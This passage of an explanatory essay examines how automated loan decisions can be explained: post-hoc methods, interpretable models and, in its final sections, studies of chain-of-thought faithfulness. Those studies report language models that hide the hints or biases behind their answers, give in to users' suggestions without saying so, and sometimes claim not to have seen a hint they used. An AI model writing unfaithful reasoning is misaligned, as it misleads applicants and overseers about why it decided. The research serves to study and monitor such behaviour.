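Research since then has made the problem look more serious. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that such explanations can be uninformative for complex models. They also say that developers can train a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. Outsiders find it hard to audit explanations afterwards. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola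 and Sheppard (2026) conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons in the same way about different groups. For example, a model might approve a man and a woman with identical finances but penalise her more for debt, and an approval rate wouldn't reveal this either.

### Unstable explanations

LIME chooses its altered cases at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME. With only three conditions, a few thousand samples would make the variation negligible, but it can be much larger in a model with hundreds of inputs. A lender can check by running the method 20 times on the same application and seeing whether the main reasons stay the same. If they change, the lender shouldn't include them in a letter to the applicant.

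Explanations can also differ sharply between two almost identical people. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, considers this unavoidable when a simple model is used to approximate a complex one. The criticism is fair when the complex model treats both people alike. But the invented lender's model can score an applicant whose debts are 40.1% of income 25 points lower than one whose debts are 39.9%, and a faithful explanation has to change just as abruptly.

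Leonelli also argues that LIME and SHAP have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind a decision, so anyone who challenges such an explanation is challenging an approximation rather than the model. This is largely right about LIME but overstated for exact SHAP values, which come from the model's own outputs and add up to the score. However, SHAP values compress many outputs into one number per feature. An applicant who sees "B −17.5, C −12.5" can't tell that the two conditions lowered the score mostly in combination.

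### How the methods score against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure how well ten post-hoc methods could support the explanations the Act requires. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and brevity. A legal expert among them decided which properties each article of the Act demands, and a formula combined each method's ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each article.

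The table gives the paper's ratings for the properties it treats as relevant to Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision. DiCE is a program that generates several different counterfactuals. The paper reports overall scores for SHAP and anchors, and the scores for DiCE and LIME follow from its formula.

| Method | Includes only features that matter | Leaves out no feature that matters | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity | Overall score for Article 86 |
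|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the instructions that providers must give deployers under Articles 13 and 14, and for the technical documentation under Article 11. LIME, anchors and DiCE were not eligible for the documentation because they explain single cases, and the documentation must describe the whole system. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or a related method as the main evidence and adding simple rules or counterfactuals for readers who need a shorter explanation.

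The ranking is a reasonable starting point, but the decimals make it look more exact than it is. The researchers ran no new tests of the methods. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. The ranking held when they moderately changed the legal weights, but they did not test changes to the ratings themselves. SHAP's 4 for resistance to manipulation looks too high given the experiments by Slack and colleagues, and its two 5s apply to exact values, which are often impractical to compute for models with many features.

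Sovrano and colleagues state that a high score does not prove compliance. No method in the table can show whether an employee treated the score of 40 as binding, which is part of what a deployer must explain under Article 86.

### What the methods are good for

The main practical advantage of post-hoc methods is that they work on almost any model. A lender can use the same tool to compare a neural network with a simpler model, or to explain a new model when it replaces the old one. Critics argue that important decisions should use interpretable models instead, but many organisations already depend on complex ones and need some way to examine them.

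There is good evidence that the methods help people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions. At first, 10 people trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered to the prediction, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

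In another of their experiments, a model learned to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of test messages from the same collection, but only 57% of websites about the two subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The researchers asked people without expertise in machine learning to mark words the model should ignore. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained models did much better on the websites.

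Both models had faults that were obvious once someone pointed to them, and subtler faults may be harder to recognise. The experiments also did not test whether explanations improve a reviewer's decisions about people or help anyone win an appeal. But engineers can check what LIME or SHAP suggests. If an attribution suggests, for example, that a credit model relies on the time of day people apply, they can remove that feature, retrain the model and measure the difference.

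Günther and colleagues are otherwise very critical of post-hoc methods, but accept that their limits may not matter much for debugging or exploring data. A false explanation may waste an engineer's afternoon, but it can lead an applicant to spend months paying off the wrong debt, and the applicant usually can't rerun the model to check the explanation.

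## Must a more accurate model be harder to explain?

An organisation can avoid many of the problems with post-hoc methods by choosing a model that people can read directly. Researchers disagree about how much less accurate such a model would be.

According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners hesitate to give up the high accuracy of black-box models and prefer to construct explanations afterwards. On this view, accurate predictions often depend on patterns too complicated for a table of points, and a method such as LIME or SHAP can explain the predictions.

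Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black box models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. She wants organisations to design interpretable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, most of them can't know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using one.

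Other critics think both camps overrate explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, such as lithium for mood disorders, and that careful testing matters more than explaining the mechanism. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues similarly argued that current methods for explaining AI in health care can't show whether a decision about an individual patient is right, and recommended thorough validation instead.

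### Models that people can read

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. A sparse tree has very few questions. The invented lender could replace its formula with this one:

1. Do debts exceed 40% of income? If not, approve.
2. If they do, did the applicant miss a payment in the last year? If so, refuse. Otherwise, approve.

This tree makes the same decision as the formula for all eight kinds of applicant without using income. It doesn't produce a score, so the lender couldn't use it to set interest rates.

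Most programs build a tree by choosing the best question at each step, without reconsidering earlier ones. Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole, which takes much longer.

A scoring system adds or subtracts points for a few conditions. SCHUFA's new score is one, and the lender's formula nearly is, except for the joint penalty for heavy debts and a missed payment. The lender could remove that penalty and still make the same eight decisions with a threshold of 60:

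score = 80 − 5A − 15B − 15C

An explainable boosting machine allows more detail. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) describes the family of models to which it belongs, called generalised additive models. Each feature has its own curve, known as a shape function, and the prediction depends on the sum of the values read from the curves:

score = constant + g₁(income) + g₂(debts) + g₃(payment history)

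The curve for debts could stay flat up to 30% of income, fall gently between 30% and 40%, and fall steeply above 40%. Anyone who can read a graph can look up the effect of a 45% debt ratio, which is the same for every applicant.

*InterpretML* (2019) introduced widely used software for building these machines. The software starts with flat curves. It makes a small correction to the income curve to reduce the prediction errors, then does the same for the debt curve, and so on, going through the features thousands of times.

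Curves for single features can't represent an interaction, which is an effect that depends on two features together. The best sum of separate effects for the lender's eight scores would be 83.75 − 10A − 17.5B − 12.5C. Under that sum, an applicant with low income and heavy debts would get 56.25 points and be refused, although the lender's formula gives them 60 and an approval. Explainable boosting machines can avoid such errors by including a few pairs of features (one pair would be enough here), each of which people can inspect as a coloured grid.

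These models are readable only when they are small. A scoring system with 500 conditions would be as hard to follow as many black boxes. There is also no agreed way to measure interpretability, and *The Price of Interpretability* argues that many definitions amount to knowing it when you see it.

### The Rashomon set

The lender's original formula, the scoring system without a joint penalty and the two-question tree all make the same decisions. With real data, many different models are often almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

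The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε }

F is the collection of models under consideration, and ε is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the best model misclassifies 20% of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 21%.

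Rudin argues that this set is often large, and that a large set of very different models probably includes a simple one. This is plausible for loans, because repayment depends partly on later events, such as illness or redundancy, that no application form contains. A complex model can't predict these events either, so its extra complexity may add very little accuracy. But the argument doesn't prove that an accurate simple model exists for every dataset, so a lender would have to look for one and test it.

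The Rashomon effect also makes explanations less certain. In the lender's original formula, low income takes 10 points off the applicant's score. In the alternative scoring system it takes off 5, and in the tree it has no effect. Each statement accurately describes its own model, but none of them shows how much income affects repayment. With real data, equally accurate models can also be wrong about different people, so an applicant's refusal may depend on which model the lender happened to choose.

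### How much accuracy do simple models lose?

The answer depends heavily on the dataset. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tested several models on seven public datasets. The table compares two simple models with XGBoost, a popular black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Scores are out of 100, and a model scores higher when it finds more of each class's members and wrongly includes fewer others.

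| Data | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applicants | 70.1 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 1.5 |
| Customers who leave a bank | 60.1 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 1.5 |
| Adults with high or low incomes | 78.2 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 2.8 |
| Spam emails | 92.1 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
| Ratings of cars | 35.8 | 93.2 | 97.4 | 4.2 |
| Types of forest | 47.6 | 84.4 | 94.2 | 9.8 |
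| Phases of a gesture | 22.4 | 44.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. On the credit data it came within 1.5 points of XGBoost, a black-box model, and that difference is too small to mean much with only 1,000 records. On the forest data, XGBoost was far better than either logistic regression or a decision tree. It is a mistake to try only one simple model. On the car ratings, logistic regression did badly, but a decision tree did almost as well as XGBoost.

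Both simple models in the table are decades old. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) evaluated newer generalised additive models, which can capture curved relationships while remaining readable. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) regard that work as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but criticise its narrow choice of datasets and models.

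Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 216 datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. They count sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for sorting cases into two classes, but four appear in both groups, so only twelve are distinct. They tuned each method separately for each dataset but kept the models small, for example by limiting decision trees to six levels of questions.

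Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, were best at predicting numbers, such as prices. There was no stable ranking for sorting cases into two classes, such as borrowers who repay and borrowers who don't. Explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and the naive Bayes method did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped. The researchers also tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and the balance between the classes. This worked fairly well for tasks that involved predicting numbers but hardly at all for tasks that involved sorting cases.

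A lender therefore can't look up the best interpretable model for predicting defaults and has to try several, which can take a lot of computing. Programs that search for the best small decision tree produced smaller trees than ordinary programs did, but the trees were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to produce.

The study compares interpretable methods only with each other, so it can help a lender choose between a tree and a boosting machine, but it cannot show what the lender would gain from a neural network.

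### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models, such as TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2, may now be the strongest competitors to simple models. Developers train them on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. A lender can then supply its past loans and a new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. These models are very accurate, but their predictions come from many layers of calculation that people can't follow.

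Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, try to combine this accuracy with readable predictions. Their method, TICL³, works as follows:

1. TabICLv2 makes a prediction for every past case.
2. A program fits one weighted sum of the features to all these predictions.
3. For a new applicant, the program finds the 400 past cases that TabICLv2 represents as most similar.
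4. It fits a second weighted sum to the errors that the first one makes on those cases.
5. It adds the two sums together to get the prediction and each feature's contribution.

The researchers tested the method in 386 evaluations on four collections of datasets. TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. It beat CatBoost, another black box made of many trees, in 266 evaluations. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with an average that weights every evaluation equally.

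| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

Explainable boosting machines were 1.1 points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. Eisenberg and colleagues ran them without interactions between features and did not tune them, so they might have done better with both. Billa and colleagues blame the lack of interactions for an earlier study in which explainable boosting machines did worse than a rival. CatBoost, a black box, also ran with fixed settings, so tuning could have helped it too. Eisenberg and colleagues trained each model on at most 1,600 records, and the gaps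 might be quite different for a bank with a million past loans.

Its weighted sums make TICL³ look easier to explain than it is. The contributions add up exactly to the score, but they don't show why the program selected those 400 past cases. An applicant's income could have a contribution of zero and still have determined which cases the program compared them with. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a small change in the application can lead the program to select different cases and substantially change the explanation.

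Every applicant also gets their own formula. On ten of the datasets, the weighted sum that everyone shares was right in 76% of cases, and adding the individual correction raised this to 90%. Much of the method's accuracy therefore comes from treating people differently. Two applicants with the same debts could lose different numbers of points for them, and a lender would struggle to justify the difference by pointing to a selection process that nobody can read.

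A readable formula may not identify the factors that matter either. In four artificial tasks where known features determined each outcome, TICL³ scored 0.54 on average for finding those features, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was better than the other interpretable models tested, but LIME, applied to TabICLv2, scored about 0.71. TICL³'s weights still have the advantage that they determine its predictions, whereas LIME's only describe another model's behaviour.

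Another approach explains a prediction by pointing to similar cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. A reviewer could see, for example, that 14 of the 20 most similar borrowers had defaulted. The paper reports that the modified model matches existing foundation models on 55 datasets. In the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, however, it was between 0.5 and 4.7 points less accurate than TabICLv2, depending on the version and the collection. As with TICL³, a complex model determines which borrowers count as similar.

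Elhadri and colleagues took a third approach with XNNTab, a neural network whose final prediction is a weighted sum of patterns described by short rules. It scored 70.0 on the credit data, about the same as logistic regression. A reader would have to inspect an average of 19 rules to understand one credit decision, although Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. A separate program writes the rules after training, and it can't always find one for a pattern. Logistic regression would be the better choice for this dataset because it is about as accurate and much easier to read.

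### When does an explanation add information?

If a black-box model is clearly more accurate, a lender may want to keep it and explain its decisions post hoc. Günther and colleagues asked what the recipient can learn from such an explanation beyond the decision itself.

For example, a lender might score applicants using a model with a single feature, debts as a percentage of income (d in the formulas). One applicant has debts of 60% of income and a score of 40. The lender also gives them a gradient explanation, which describes how the score responds to a tiny change in debt. It tells them that around 60%, each additional percentage point of debt lowers the score by one point. The applicant wants to know how their score would change if they reduced their debts to 40% of income.

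The theorem compares two sets of models:

1. Start with F, every model the applicant considers possible.
2. Keep the models that give this applicant a score of 40. Günther and colleagues call this set F_predict.
3. Of those, keep the models that would also produce the same explanation. This is F_explain.
4. Pick some other people at random and list the combinations of scores that each set allows for them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of picking people for whom F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict.

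Suppose the applicant knows that the model is a straight line. Many lines give a score of 40 at 60%, but only one of them also falls by one point per percentage point:

score = 100 − d

If debts were 40% of income, the score would be 60 and the lender would approve the loan. The explanation describes the whole model.

Now suppose the line may have tiny ripples in it. The following model, with the sine in radians, also fits everything the lender said:

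score = 40 − 0.1 × sin(10 × (d − 60))

At 60%, the score is 40 and the curve falls by one point per percentage point. But the score always stays between 39.9 and 40.1, so an applicant who reduced their debts to 40% would still be refused. The slope comes from a small ripple in the curve and is no guide to the overall pattern. The general proof works the same way, because someone could bend a model's curve very close to the applicant to produce any slope there without changing the scores of any finite list of other people.

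Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth models, even if their slopes are limited | Models whose slopes are limited and can't change too abruptly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and additive models built from such trees | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with a precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
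| Anchor with a precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth, and all continuous models | Trees with a known maximum depth, and models whose scores can't change too fast, if the lender also gives the counterfactual's score |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, and all continuous models |

In the one-feature model, for example, SHAP might give an applicant who scored 40 a value of −25, the difference between their score and the average. The applicant could work out that the average is 65, but not what any other particular person would score, because a sufficiently deep tree could give any scores to a finite list of people and keep the same average by adjusting everyone else's. An anchor might be that the lender refuses 97% of people with debts above 50% of income, but anyone the applicant asks about could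 be in the other 3%. If the figure were 100%, the applicant would know that the lender refuses everyone with debts above that level.

A lender might use a counterfactual to explain a refusal, telling an applicant with a debt ratio of 60% that it would approve a ratio of 40%. If the model can be arbitrarily irregular, it might still refuse someone with a ratio of 39%. But if 40% is the closest ratio that leads to approval, the applicant knows that every ratio between 40% and 60% leads to refusal. Programs for finding counterfactuals usually can't guarantee that they have found the closest one.

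These results hold even if the lender is honest and calculates every explanation exactly. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since any finite number of them can remain uninformative.

Explainable boosting machines are additive models, so SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. But that contribution is only one point on the feature's curve, which shows how the score changes with the feature's value. An applicant who learns that their debts lowered their score by 17 points still doesn't know how slightly lower debts would affect it, so the lender should show them the curve.

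The theorems are less damaging to post-hoc methods in practice than they may sound. They concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future research. Real models also have limits; the CatBoost models in the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, for example, had 300 trees with at most six levels each. But an explanation can be informative in the mathematical sense and still reveal almost nothing useful, and applicants rarely receive any information about a model's limits.

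A lender can supply some of that information. If it guarantees that more debt never raises the score, an approval at 40% implies an approval at every lower ratio, as long as nothing else changes. Developers can build this guarantee into many models, including explainable boosting machines. The lender can also run its own model on thousands of altered applications before it sends a letter.

### Is testing enough?

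London's comparison with medicine illustrates that a readable model can be wrong. The lender's formula is completely transparent, but only repayment data could show whether a missed payment should count for 5 points or 50. Patients would be right to prefer an accurate black box to a readable model that misses more tumours.

The comparison is weaker for loans. A clinical trial can give a drug to some patients and not to others, and then compare the results. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its tests leave out the group with the most reason to complain. Testing also measures errors across many cases, so a model that is right about 95% of applicants may still have used a stranger's missed payment to decide a particular application.

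An organisation in the EU can't choose testing instead of explanation, because the GDPR requires both accurate data and meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The strongest point Ghassemi and colleagues make is that a plausible explanation shouldn't be treated as evidence that a decision is correct. Testing has to provide that evidence for both simple and complex models.

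### Choosing a model

A deployer can settle much of the dispute for its own data. It can train a sparse tree, a scoring system and an explainable boosting machine alongside the best available black box, tune them all with equal care, and compare them on recent cases kept out of training and tuning. If one of the simple models is about as accurate, the deployer has little reason to use the black box.

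If the black box is more accurate, the deployer should work out what the difference is worth. Suppose it is right about 1.5 more applicants in every 100, and the lender handles 10,000 applications a year. It would then make 150 fewer mistakes a year. Using the earlier figures, a wrongful refusal costs the lender 500 euros in lost profit and a failed loan costs it 4,500 euros. The black box would therefore save the lender about 75,000 euros a year if all 150 mistakes were wrongful refusals, and 675,000 euros if all were failed loans. In the first case, applicants would benefit from the accuracy too, because 150 fewer people a year would be wrongly refused a loan.

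The lender has to weigh this against the work of producing and checking post-hoc explanations, and the risk that a court finds them inadequate. Rudin's position implies that whoever proposes a black box should have to show it is necessary. That is a sensible rule for decisions about people, and the lender can apply it by approving a black box only after someone has documented a serious attempt at a simple model.

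A simple model doesn't guarantee an explanation. Organisations have failed to explain systems that consisted of little more than arithmetic.

### Images and free text

Simple models work best when each feature already means something, as income and debts do. In a photograph, the features are the colours of millions of dots. A scoring system that deducted points for a dark dot in row 212 would be easy to calculate, but it would be very inaccurate and explain nothing. Words mean more on their own than dots do, but a model that only counts words can't reliably distinguish "I have never missed a payment" from "I have missed a payment".

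Rudin includes computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace black boxes. Interpretable vision models still need a neural network to recognise shapes, so people can read only part of the process. Post-hoc methods have a similar limitation with images. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a heat map on a chest X-ray can show which area influenced a diagnosis, but not what the model detected there.

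An organisation can often confine the complex model to the part of the task that needs it. The lender could use a language model to extract the annual income from a payslip, show that figure to the applicant for correction, and apply its own formula. Anyone could check the 34,800 euros against the payslip, so the lender would not have to explain how the language model read it. This doesn't work if the lender uses the language model to judge whether an applicant's letter sounds trustworthy, because the letter contains no figure to compare with the answer.

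## Can the decisions of language models be explained?

Language models now screen job applications, summarise case files for officials and, as agents, carry out whole tasks. Unlike a scoring model, they can write out reasons. Suppose the invented lender gave a language model the applicant's complete file and asked for a decision. The model might return "refuse" with a polite paragraph about heavy debts and a missed payment, which the lender could paste into a letter.

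Many researchers treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought (a model's written reasoning) and estimated that 244 of them regarded it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, the estimate was 16 out of 42.

When a language model explains its own decision, the explanation is only more output from the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such text can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful to how the model reached the decision, so a lender's letter based on it may not meet the GDPR's standard. A lender that doesn't want to rely on the model's explanation can try to examine the calculations inside the model, or build the system so that the language model never makes the decision.

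### Planting a hint

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they plant a reason and look for it in the text. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint claims that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
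4. Check whether the reasoning text in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the text acknowledges the hint. If 30 of 100 answers switch and the text acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt contained example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the next question too, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design as a comparison of cases that differ in a biasing feature, which affects the answer but appears in none of the reasoning texts. The written reasoning therefore can't be the only thing that determines the answer.

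Developers have since trained reasoning models, which routinely write long chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two of them with six kinds of hint. According to Young, the reasoning text mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful texts were longer than the faithful ones, so a lender shouldn't assume that a long explanation is complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which models used a hint but wrote that they had not seen one.

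Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are public. The share of hints that the models acknowledged in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a lot. The reasoning acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. A loan file that already contains a provisional refusal resembles the second kind of hint more than the first.

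The exact percentages are not very reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test but 39% in Anthropic's, probably partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Two automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 texts gave average rates of 70% and 83%.

Young also found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint far more often than the final answer, which is the part a user normally sees. By a rough keyword count, the figures were about 87.5% and 28.6% of cases. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they were 93% and zero. A lender that stores only the final answer could therefore be discarding the more informative text.

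Newer models still do not always record what influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested several models at different levels of reasoning effort. When a user stated a preference openly and GPT-OSS-120B followed it, the reasoning text recorded this in 15% of cases at low effort and 82% at high effort. The rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 77% to 93%, while the rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two other models hardly changed. Higher effort did not make any of the models follow the preference noticeably less often, so a lender that paid for more reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B could get a better record of the model's bias without noticeably reducing it.

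### Loan decisions with an unmentioned cause

Exam questions with planted hints are quite different from loan decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions, and looked for influences that nobody had planted.

A separate language model read 30 applications for each task and suggested facts that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of their writing. For each fact, the researchers made two versions of each application that differed only in that fact, and compared the decisions. They reported a hidden bias if the decisions shifted in one direction more than chance could explain and the reasoning cited the fact in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decisions differed.

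In one pair of loan applications, identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio in both decisions, calling it an insurmountable concern in the refusal and a weakness outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, and anyone who read only the refusal would have found it sensible.

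Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women slightly in loan decisions without mentioning gender. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone.

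The applications were synthetic, and all seven models are now at least a year old. In a test where the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method found 85% of the biases. But it measures a tendency across many people, so an average shift of 3.7 points doesn't show that religion decided any particular refusal. To investigate one refusal, the lender would have to run that applicant's file many times with and without the sentence, and even then it would learn only how the model tends to treat the file.

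Language models can contradict themselves even when no sensitive fact is involved. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Rates ranged from 0.04% to 13% across models.

### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation unfaithful?

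A summary can omit a cause and still be accurate about the causes it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. The test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts from their three small models as unfaithful, so they examined those texts in other ways.

One check replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. A hint can therefore change the reasoning, which can then change the answer, without the text mentioning the hint.

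Zaman and Srivastava also generated many reasoning texts for the same question. The chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the Stanford professor hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For hints in the form of hidden data or visual marks, generating more texts hardly raised that chance. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help the lender much. If religion changed the decision, a letter that accurately describes the applicant's debts but omits religion leaves out the fact the applicant would most want to contest.

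A planted cue can also reduce how much the visible reasoning affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 answers with and without a cue and counted the reasoning steps that affected the answer. Far fewer steps affected it with the cue, even when the model would have given the same answer without it. A reader would see orderly reasoning in both cases and couldn't tell which steps mattered.

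### When a model has to write down its reasoning

The best argument for trusting chains of thought is that a model may need them to solve hard problems. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one step. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, much as a person uses paper for long division. If the model can't solve the problem without these notes, they should contain at least some of the calculation that led to its answer.

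METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this idea. The researchers gave models mathematics problems too hard for them, with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the researchers found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

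Even when the reasoning did not disclose the clue, it usually showed that the model had used it. A second model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks. The researchers told a model called Tulu that they thought a wrong answer was correct. On arithmetic questions, the fully trained model gave in 90% of the time when it answered at once and 1% of the time when it reasoned first. On general knowledge questions, reasoning reduced the rate only from 96% to 65%. The researchers searched 109 reasoning texts in which Tulu or another model had given in on a knowledge question, and found none that mentioned the suggestion.

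These results are less reassuring for decisions about people than for arithmetic. To add up five debts, a model has to write down some of its working, and anyone can check the sum. But a foreign name or an informal tone can easily influence a decision without being mentioned in the model's written reasoning, and these are the kinds of influence applicants have most reason to fear.

### Can the explanation predict the next decision?

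Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a more practical test. A faithful explanation from a model should help someone predict what the model will decide about a similar person.

They gave 18 models short profiles from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who leave their jobs. Each model made a prediction and explained it. Other models then tried to guess its answer for a profile that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

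gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

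However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessing models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

In the income task, misleading explanations were about 40% more likely when a person's education changed, while changes in sex or race made no difference. The researchers therefore didn't find that models mainly misdescribed their use of sensitive facts. This is less worrying than the loan results from Arcuschin and colleagues, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

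The lender can run the same kind of test before it sends a letter. If the model's explanation gives the missed payment as the decisive reason, an employee can delete it from the file and run the model again several times. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. This check takes little effort and treats the explanation as a suggestion to test.

### Will reasoning text stay readable?

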